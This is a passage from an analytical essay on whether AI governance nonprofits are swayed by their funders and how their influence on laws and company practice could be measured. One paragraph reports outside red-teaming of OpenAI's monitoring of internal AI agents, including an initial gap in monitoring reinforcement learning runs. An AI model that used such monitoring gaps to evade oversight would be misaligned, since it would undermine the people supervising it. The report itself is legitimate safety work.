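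The emails Ochigame quotes were written at the time, so they are stronger evidence than memory alone. They show that some members thought the Partnership had blunted their objections, but not that a company asked for this. Ochigame named no company that had objected to a draft. Ochigame also disclosed having volunteered for a group that wants to abolish prisons.

The Partnership's April 2019 report on risk assessment tools was harsher than Ochigame's account suggests. It listed ten minimum requirements for the tools, found that most were not being met, and advised policymakers either to meet them or to stop using the tools in decisions to lock people up. The staff also added a sentence saying many experts believe it is unjust to detain anyone on a score alone, without an individual hearing.

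Ochigame called that sentence a "meek concession", but it favoured the critics and is the only change between draft and final text that the account documents. The remaining disagreement was about principle. A list of requirements implies that a good enough tool would be acceptable. Ochigame and the lab's other objectors thought improving the tools could not make them fair, because they are usually trained on records of arrests and convictions, which are poor measures of what people have done and partly reflect whom the police choose to stop.

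The report is therefore good evidence against the claim that the Partnership simply produced what companies wanted, though weaker than it first appears. As Ochigame pointed out, none of the big companies in the Partnership sold pretrial tools, so criticism of the tools did them no harm. SB 10 never took effect, because voters rejected it in a referendum in November 2020.

### Why Access Now left and others stayed

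Facial recognition is a better test, since Amazon and Microsoft were among its best-known suppliers. The Partnership produced educational material on it in 2020 but took no position on whether anyone should use it, according to VentureBeat (2020).

Access Now resigned from the Partnership on 13 October that year, after about a year as a member. It had joined hoping to influence companies, while warning that ethical principles were only a first step and needed binding rules behind them. It gave two main reasons in its resignation letter. It had not found that the Partnership changed its member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically. It also wanted a ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that allows mass surveillance, and concluded that the Partnership's output could never match that position.

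Access Now complained of "an increasingly smaller role for civil society", but did not allege that a funder had altered a report. More than half of the Partnership's members were nonprofits by then. Civil society's role could still have been shrinking, because having many members in a forum does not give a group influence over what the companies in it do.

Terah Lyons, who led the Partnership at the time, answered that changing industry practice takes years and that the Partnership's programmes had been running for only two. She told VentureBeat that some members had already made small changes, and mentioned Facebook and Microsoft's participation in a deepfake detection challenge. She declined to name the companies involved in the Partnership's work on fairness. On facial recognition, she said the Partnership decided case by case where it could have the most effect.

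Lyons was partly right about the timing. DeepMind adopted the Partnership's advice on paying data workers two years later, and a group that existed only to save its backers money would not advise paying more than the local living wage. Her answer on facial recognition is less convincing, because a body with Amazon, Microsoft and leading civil liberties groups as members was unusually well placed to comment usefully on it. By October 2020 the Partnership had done no research on how AI concentrates power in large technology companies, although it had begun a project on sharing AI's economic benefits more widely.

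The Partnership may have stayed silent because its members could not agree. Some, such as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), campaigned for bans while others sold the product. In that case, the Partnership would have stayed silent even if companies had paid it nothing. But its silence suited the sellers, and their membership made agreement impossible. A rule against earmarked donations would not have solved this, though publishing a majority and a minority view might have.

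The ACLU and the AI Now Institute, a research group that often attacks the power of technology companies, both remained partners. Neither seems to have explained publicly why it stayed. Membership requires little of such a group and gives it regular contact with company staff, and the ACLU has also had a director on the board. The ACLU still campaigned against facial recognition while it was a partner. Their staying doesn't mean Access Now was wrong to leave, since a small organisation may reasonably spend its limited time elsewhere.

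The charge that companies borrow other members' reputations applies most to these nonprofits. One of Ochigame's colleagues wrote that the presence of the ACLU and MIT served a "legitimating function", and that no nonprofit had any power in the Partnership. Nonprofits hold half the board seats, so the claim about power went too far, but the one about legitimacy is harder to dismiss. A company gains some respectability from belonging to the same organisation as the ACLU, whether or not it takes the ACLU's advice. Outsiders cannot easily tell whose advice prevailed, because the Partnership rarely discloses which members contributed to a position paper.

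AI Now's history is also a reason not to judge an organisation by its early donors. The Intercept listed it among the institutes that had taken money from Microsoft, Google and DeepMind, and it later became one of the industry's sharpest critics.

### One network of donors

GovAI and CAIS, by contrast, have been funded mainly by donors connected with effective altruism. Critics say those donors built a field around one set of worries: that advanced AI could escape control or help someone kill millions of people.

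In October 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid for AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics quoted by *Politico* feared that the fellows would steer officials towards distant dangers and towards licensing rules that favoured leading companies. Horizon and Open Philanthropy denied that the fellowships promoted a policy agenda. Technology companies such as Google and Microsoft were also funding staff in Congress, according to another *Politico* report that year, which Wei and colleagues cite.

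Shazeda Ahmed and four co-authors made the scholarly version of the argument in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They described a community held together by shared moral convictions and examined four of its activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Each activity reinforces the others. A student might read a forum, get career advice from its participants, win a prize for work on a problem those participants consider important, and then be hired to judge the next applicants. Members bring their assumptions with them when they move into companies, universities and government.

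CAIS's courses and competitions fit this description, and so do GovAI's fellowships. But a shared culture doesn't prove that a community is wrong. Climate scientists and epidemiologists also train one another, apply to the same funders and worry about similar things. The community's reliability depends on whether outsiders can challenge its claims and whether its funders would pay for work that contradicted them.

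The donors defend their funding of AI safety by saying the field was neglected. The founding dates give this some support, because the concern came before most of the money. Allan Dafoe began his research in 2016, and Open Philanthropy's listed grants to GovAI start in 2020, although it had supported Dafoe's work earlier. Dafoe didn't need funding to become concerned about advanced AI, but far fewer people could have worked on the problem for a living without the donors.

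GovAI's publications give mixed evidence on whether it neglects some topics. Dafoe's 2018 research agenda covered unemployment and authoritarian government, and GovAI employs researchers who study AI's effects on workers. But GovAI's main subject is still security, and its grants, fellowships and best-known papers mostly concern security too. CAIS covers a narrower range of topics, though in 2026 it began publishing a dashboard of wages lost to AI.

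Philanthropic funders also have closer ties to the companies than GovAI's list of funders suggests. Jaan Tallinn, who supplies most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation made the Open Philanthropy grants, invested in the same round. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and received a board seat for its co-founder, Holden Karnofsky. He joined Anthropic in 2025 and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

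These links create a motive to go easy on Anthropic, but there is little recorded evidence that GovAI or CAIS did. In 2025 GovAI researchers criticised reasoning much like that which Anthropic used a year later to defend loosening its safety policy. CAIS got most of its recorded money for 2023 and 2024 from Moskovitz's foundation, and later led a public campaign against Anthropic. But its last recorded grant from the foundation was in 2023, so it may have had less to lose by the time of the campaign.

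OpenAI's nonprofit gave CAIS a small grant in 2024, the same year that the CAIS Action Fund sponsored SB 1047 and OpenAI opposed it. The grant evidently did not lead the two sides to agree on the bill.

Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding to protect against industry influence. GovAI has no corporate donors, but its dependence on one philanthropic funder leaves it open to that funder's influence.

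### Hendrycks and the AI companies

Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS, has had closer ties to AI companies than anyone else who runs one of these organisations. The earliest was his role as an adviser to Elon Musk's xAI, which Peters and Roth reported in July 2023 in *Dan Hendrycks appointed to advise Musk's xAI*, less than two months after CAIS published its statement on extinction. According to VentureBeat, Musk had played a key role in persuading AI leaders to sign that statement.

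Hendrycks told TIME that xAI would probably become a leading developer because of Musk's wealth, and that he would rather help make its systems safe. He said he held no shares and took a salary of $1 a year to avoid a conflict of interest. He was still advising xAI on those terms in April 2025, according to *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), a biography from the Singapore Conference on AI.

Goldman (2024) reported in *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* that Hendrycks had also become an adviser to Scale AI in November 2024. CAIS was building Humanity's Last Exam with Scale AI at the time. Four months later he published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang.

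The one clear financial interest was Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan, a company he helped found that tests AI systems and sells protection for them. He held the stake while the Action Fund was promoting SB 1047, a bill whose testing and audit requirements could have brought Gray Swan customers. After critics pointed this out in July 2024, Hendrycks said he would give up his shares and continue as an unpaid adviser. He also challenged the investors who opposed the bill to prove that their own motives were as pure.

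Giving up the shares removed the financial motive, but he did so only after the conflict had become public and five months after the bill was introduced. There is no evidence that he supported the bill to make money. He had argued for testing and monitoring AI systems since at least 2021, before Gray Swan existed. The Action Fund should still have disclosed the interest when it began promoting the bill, because legislators could not otherwise take it into account.

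Hendrycks advises xAI for a dollar a year, which is not much of a motive either, but access and loyalty may be. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without publishing a safety report, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it. Hendrycks replied publicly that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but the company had not released the results, as *TechCrunch* reported. The model card followed in August. His reply may have been accurate, and an adviser could be expected to know, but he was asking people to trust a company's unpublished tests while heading a safety charity.

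The November 2026 campaign against Anthropic raises the question more directly. In summer 2025 a panel convened by the Future of Life Institute graded AI companies on safety and gave Anthropic the highest grade, a C+, and xAI a D. On safety record alone, xAI would have been the more obvious target. CAIS's stated reason for choosing Anthropic is that, unlike xAI, it trades on a reputation for safety that it does not deserve. That reason is coherent, and many signatories had no evident stake in xAI. Constantin names the Harvard law professors Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe among them, but Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI, also signed.

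In the same month, Hendrycks announced that he no longer advises AI companies. This removes a current conflict of interest but does not show how he would have acted without the earlier ones. An equally prominent CAIS campaign about xAI's safety record would be much better evidence of independence.

### A claim about frightened groups

Hendrycks also claimed that some groups privately supported the MisAnthropic Statement but would not sign it for fear of losing funding. He named neither the groups nor the funders, and no group has publicly confirmed the claim, so it rests on his word alone. If true, it would help explain why more safety organisations did not join his campaign.

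Such influence is plausible, however. *AI Industry Philanthropy and the Future of Nonprofit Independence* (Varela, 2026) describes grants and free staff worth hundreds of millions of dollars that AI companies are offering nonprofits, including a $150 million Anthropic programme called Claude Corps. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, and the company's stock-market debut made that wealth much easier to donate. A safety group that hopes for some of this money has a reason to be polite to AI companies, even if nobody has threatened it.

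A group might also have chosen not to sign because it thinks Anthropic is safer than its competitors, dislikes the statement's tone or refuses to appear beside accelerationists. A missing signature doesn't show which reason applied. An anonymous survey of safety organisations on whether they had avoided criticising a company because of money would reveal more than the list of missing names. A journalist could also confirm the claim with a few of the groups without naming them.

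### Which version fits which organisation

For the Partnership, the evidence best supports the view that company ties keep some topics out of its work and let companies borrow the reputation of other members. In 2020 it said nothing about a product that two of its funders sold, and its well-known nonprofits lend corporate members credibility that they may not have earned. Company ties may also have changed its conclusions, but this is unproven. The Partnership could help settle this by publishing members' comments on its drafts, as governments often do with consultation responses.

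The criticism that funding leaves some topics out applies to GovAI in a milder form. Its main donors chose to fund people who already thought advanced AI was the most important subject, so they did not have to suppress anything. That choice affects which experts a minister meets, but GovAI's research has to be judged on its arguments. Companies may improve their reputations somewhat when their employees write papers with GovAI staff. *Frontier AI Regulation*, for example, had eight company authors.

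Doubts about CAIS concern Hendrycks's loyalties more than its donors. His ties to xAI and Scale AI give outsiders a reason to question why CAIS singled out Anthropic, and xAI gained an association with a respected safety researcher for a dollar a year. No public evidence shows that either company changed what CAIS published, and the Action Fund's support for SB 1047 shows that CAIS was willing to back costly rules for developers, including xAI.

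The Alliance has had no insider critic like Ochigame and no public resignation like Access Now's, so there is less evidence about it. Consultancies that sell AI services help to write its reports, which makes advice against using AI unlikely, and companies held most of the seats on its first steering committee. This supports the charge that topics are left out, but the evidence is about who wrote the reports, and nobody outside the Forum has seen what they omitted.

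## How can their influence be measured?

An organisation has influenced a law or a company if the outcome would have been different without it. Nobody can rerun events without the Partnership or GovAI, so every estimate of their influence is partly a guess about what would otherwise have happened.

Influence is harder to attribute when several bodies recommend the same thing. Between June and October 2023, the Presidio Recommendations, *Frontier AI Regulation*, the White House's voluntary commitments and the Partnership's guidance on foundation models all called for outsiders to test or review AI models. If a company hired outside testers the following year, the groups behind all four could claim credit, though the company might not have been following any of them.

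Companies may also promise what they already do. For example, a company already has a commercial reason to publish a model's abilities when those abilities help to sell the model. Most accounts of influence come from the organisations themselves, which have reason to list their successes and leave out advice that nobody took.

Researchers have tried to get past these problems by counting citations, tracing text through drafts and comparing companies' conduct with their promises.

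### Counting citations

*The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (Kim, Furnas and Wang, 2026) analysed about 2 million policy documents from 1998 to 2021, written by more than 200 think tanks and 100 government organisations. When government bodies cited documents that drew on scientific research, those documents came from think tanks more often than from other government bodies or international organisations. An institute like GovAI, which turns research into advice, can therefore matter to officials.

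Congressional committees cited left-leaning think tanks more when Democrats were in control and right-leaning ones more when Republicans were. Some citations probably support a position that politicians already held, and counting citations doesn't distinguish these from citations of work that changed someone's mind.

*Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (2026) reports that government documents in Overton, the database that Kim and colleagues used, are also less likely to cite academic research than documents from other kinds of organisation. If a civil servant read a GovAI paper and used its argument without citing it, the count would not include that use.

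In *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education*, Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for copied wording as well as citations. They collected guidance on AI in schools from 35 US states and Puerto Rico and traced 5,351 references to 328 sources. Twenty-eight of the 36 documents cited TeachAI, a nonprofit that publishes model guidance. A few also borrowed its text. Wyoming used TeachAI's template word for word, and West Virginia and Utah adapted it.

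Memon and colleagues found 6,239 shared ten-word phrases and 88 nearly identical sentences in the comparison. The sentence count is easier to interpret. The phrase count makes the overlap look larger than it is, because a single copied passage of 30 words contains 21 overlapping ten-word phrases.

The states cited one another's work 61 times, but acknowledged taking something specific in only eight cases. The other 53 citations referred readers to another state's document. If US agencies cite the Partnership in a similar way, most of their citations also only refer readers to its documents.

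Researchers could run the same comparison between the four organisations' publications and every AI law and company safety framework since 2023. This would reveal unacknowledged borrowing, but it would miss ideas that drafters had reworded, and stock phrases such as "appropriate safeguards" would produce false matches.

### Tracing a clause from proposal to law

Tracing works best on a provision so specific that two groups are unlikely to have thought of it separately. The researcher finds the earliest text that contains it, compares successive drafts, and searches testimony and public comments for anyone who asked for the change. The evidence is strongest when a provision is missing from one draft, appears in a group's comments and is then added to the next draft. Even then, the researcher has to check whether someone else asked for it earlier.

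Influence on US federal rules is easier to trace than most because agencies must consider public comments and usually publish them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis by Love of 854 rules from 2017 to 2023. When an agency cited a comment, it had left the binding text unchanged in about two-thirds of cases. Love argues that agencies cite comments partly to build a record that will stand up in court, and that they often cite comments they reject. A citation in the explanation of a final rule therefore does not by itself show that an organisation influenced the rule.

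Tran and colleagues also studied 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Comments from civil society organisations contained 2.3 times as many citations as business comments of the same length, but Tran and colleagues did not measure whether agencies acted on the evidence cited. Some commenters cited their own work, and 38 of them, including 13 civil society organisations, made 55% of these self-citations.

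State records can be less detailed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which shaped SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI, received more than 60 responses to a draft published in March 2025. The report attributes at least a quarter of them to each of academia, business and civil society, but it doesn't name who said what, to protect respondents' privacy. An outsider can therefore link a change to a particular group only if that group published its own response.

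Elsewhere, researchers have had to infer influence from who took part. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of state AI committees' reports, concluded that industry appeared to have played a more central role than other groups in most committees' recommendations, followed by government and academia. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) lists lobbying over the EU AI Act by President Emmanuel Macron of France, large technology companies and LAION, a German nonprofit that supports open-source AI. The list does not show whose lobbying succeeded.

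Testimony can show how legislators came to see a subject. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines six US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony, to find assumptions about AI that the participants shared. This is a good way to study agenda-setting, which is probably what CAIS's 2023 statement did best. However, this method can't show whether a particular clause in legislation came from a particular witness.

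Tracing influence only as far as the statute may also miss important decisions. Under the EU AI Act, a joint committee of two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, writes the detailed technical standards. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the committee's members come largely from industry, and few academics or civil society groups take part, often because they lack money or awareness. A nonprofit could get a clause into the Act and then have no say in what that clause requires in practice.

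### Checking conduct against a promise

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments on AI to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned these into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders test its models. Two researchers separately scored each company, using only what it had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

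The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where 11 of them scored nothing and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which can't be right. None of the other five companies got full marks, so together they could have earned at most 10 of the 48 available points, or 21%.)

Wang and colleagues measured what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company with excellent but secret security would score zero. Companies that made no image or audio models received full marks for watermarking and other ways of showing where content came from, and this raised the average score to 92%. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%.

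The scores also don't show whether the commitments changed anything, because there are no scores from before the companies signed. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which it had a commercial reason to do anyway. None met the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology, a task with less commercial value.

The same problem affects comparisons between companies. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the association of leading developers, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Membership may have helped, since the association publishes advice on safety practices. But its members are also among the largest developers and have more staff to do safety work and write about it.

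In 2025 the Future of Life Institute's panel graded companies on safety in general, so a low grade does not necessarily mean that a company had broken a promise. Indicator's tests in 2025 and 2026 measured what platforms did, without relying on their disclosures, but covered only labelling.

A better study would record a company's practices before it signed, then compare the company with a similar one that didn't sign. The Partnership on AI could make this easier by asking contributors to its planned Progress Hub when each practice began. Outsiders could then see which practices began before the promise.

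### Would AI images carry labels without the Partnership?

The labelling of AI-generated media is a good subject for tracing because many of the dates are public.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2019 | The Partnership forms a committee on media integrity, and Adobe announces its Content Authenticity Initiative |
| February 2021 | Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and three other companies found C2PA |
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes a duty to disclose deepfakes |
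| January 2022 | C2PA publishes its first technical standard, and the Partnership begins drafting its framework |
| February 2023 | The Partnership publishes its framework for synthetic media |
| July 2023 | Seven AI companies promise the White House that they will develop watermarks or similar methods |
| 2024 | The EU adopts the AI Act, and California passes its AI Transparency Act |

Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a form that software can read. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for both requirements. California's law requires large providers to put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio and to offer a free detection tool. A 2025 amendment extends the law to large platforms, which must tell users when a file carries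 data about its origin.

The Partnership's framework cannot be the source of the EU's duty to disclose deepfakes, because the Commission had proposed that duty almost two years earlier. The framework is a more plausible source of the duty to mark files, which was not in the 2021 proposal. The Partnership published the framework before the EU settled the final text, but C2PA had already published a standard for recording a file's origin, and seven leading companies had promised to develop such methods by the time negotiators finished. The order of events therefore gives no reason to credit the Partnership in particular.

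The companies' behaviour has a similar explanation. In Wang and colleagues' study, six of the eight companies that made image or audio models were on C2PA's steering committee. Amazon got full marks on watermarking and provenance, although it is not a named supporter of the Partnership's framework. The comparison is imperfect because Amazon helped to found the Partnership and may have picked up its ideas in other ways.

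Without the framework, large developers and platforms would probably label AI content about as often as they do now, and about as unreliably. Some would have started later. TikTok, for instance, credits the framework with helping to shape its labelling rules. If a company would otherwise have waited for Article 50, the framework could have brought its labels forward by at most about three and a half years. The framework may have made more difference on questions that these laws barely address, such as how a broadcaster should explain an altered face or get consent from the person shown.

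The larger uncertainty is whether the Partnership's 2019 meeting led to C2PA. If it did, the Partnership's influence on labelling is much greater than the framework suggests. Emails from 2019, or accounts from founders with no stake in the Partnership's reputation, could settle this.

### Newer routes of influence

Since 2023, leading developers have found other ways to shape the rules they follow. The Frontier Model Forum, which Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, publishes technical reports on implementing safety frameworks and lets its members share information about risks. It can draw on confidential experience that GovAI's researchers may never have access to, but it is unlikely to tell its members that their frameworks are inadequate.

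More recently, outside evaluators have begun working inside AI laboratories. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. The four organisations publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

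This access can produce better evidence of influence than a company's case study. In 2026 two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored the AI agents it used internally. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* reports that when the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and reward. OpenAI now says that it monitors all such runs for its most capable models. The company may already have planned the change, but outsiders had recorded its practice beforehand.

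The third route is an *industry standards body*. OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed the idea, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Its model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under government supervision.

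The companies first wanted federal oversight for their body as well, but a draft executive order did not win enough support within the Trump administration. They then planned to launch it without the government by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The body is provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reported that it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The plan did not specify how the body would enforce its standards.

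The industry is divided over the idea. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised President Trump against it (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had separately called for binding regulation by an agency like the US aviation regulator (Axios, 2026, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*). Bill Gates said self-regulation was not enough for AI.

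Even the recent idea of a federally supervised body modelled on FINRA is hard to trace. A contributor to Lawfare proposed one in April 2026, Google published a similar plan in June, and Hassabis made his case in July. This order is consistent with the article having influenced Google, but FINRA is a well-known model that Google's staff could easily have chosen independently.

These newer bodies could take over some of the four organisations' work:

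| Organisation | Work that a newer body could take over | Work that would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | Guidance on releasing frontier models (standards body) and checks on whether developers follow it (evaluators) | Guidance for newsrooms, platforms and employers |
| GovAI | Feedback on safety frameworks (Frontier Model Forum) and reviews of compliance (certified auditors) | Research for governments and training |
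| CAIS | Tests for dangerous abilities (evaluators) and sharing companies' findings (Frontier Model Forum) | Support for bills and public criticism of developers |
| The Alliance | Little, because most of its recent advice is for organisations that use AI | Meetings between ministers and executives |

The Partnership probably has the most to lose. If the new body introduces certification, a developer that must pass its tests to stay certified will have little reason to consult a separate voluntary checklist. GovAI and CAIS do more work that companies cannot credibly do for themselves, such as advising a government on whether the industry's standards are strict enough.

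If the new body is launched, it will also affect how outsiders measure influence. A GovAI proposal could reach developers through a private working group and become an industry standard with no named author. Publishing drafts and the comments on them would let outsiders see whose proposals the companies had accepted or rejected.
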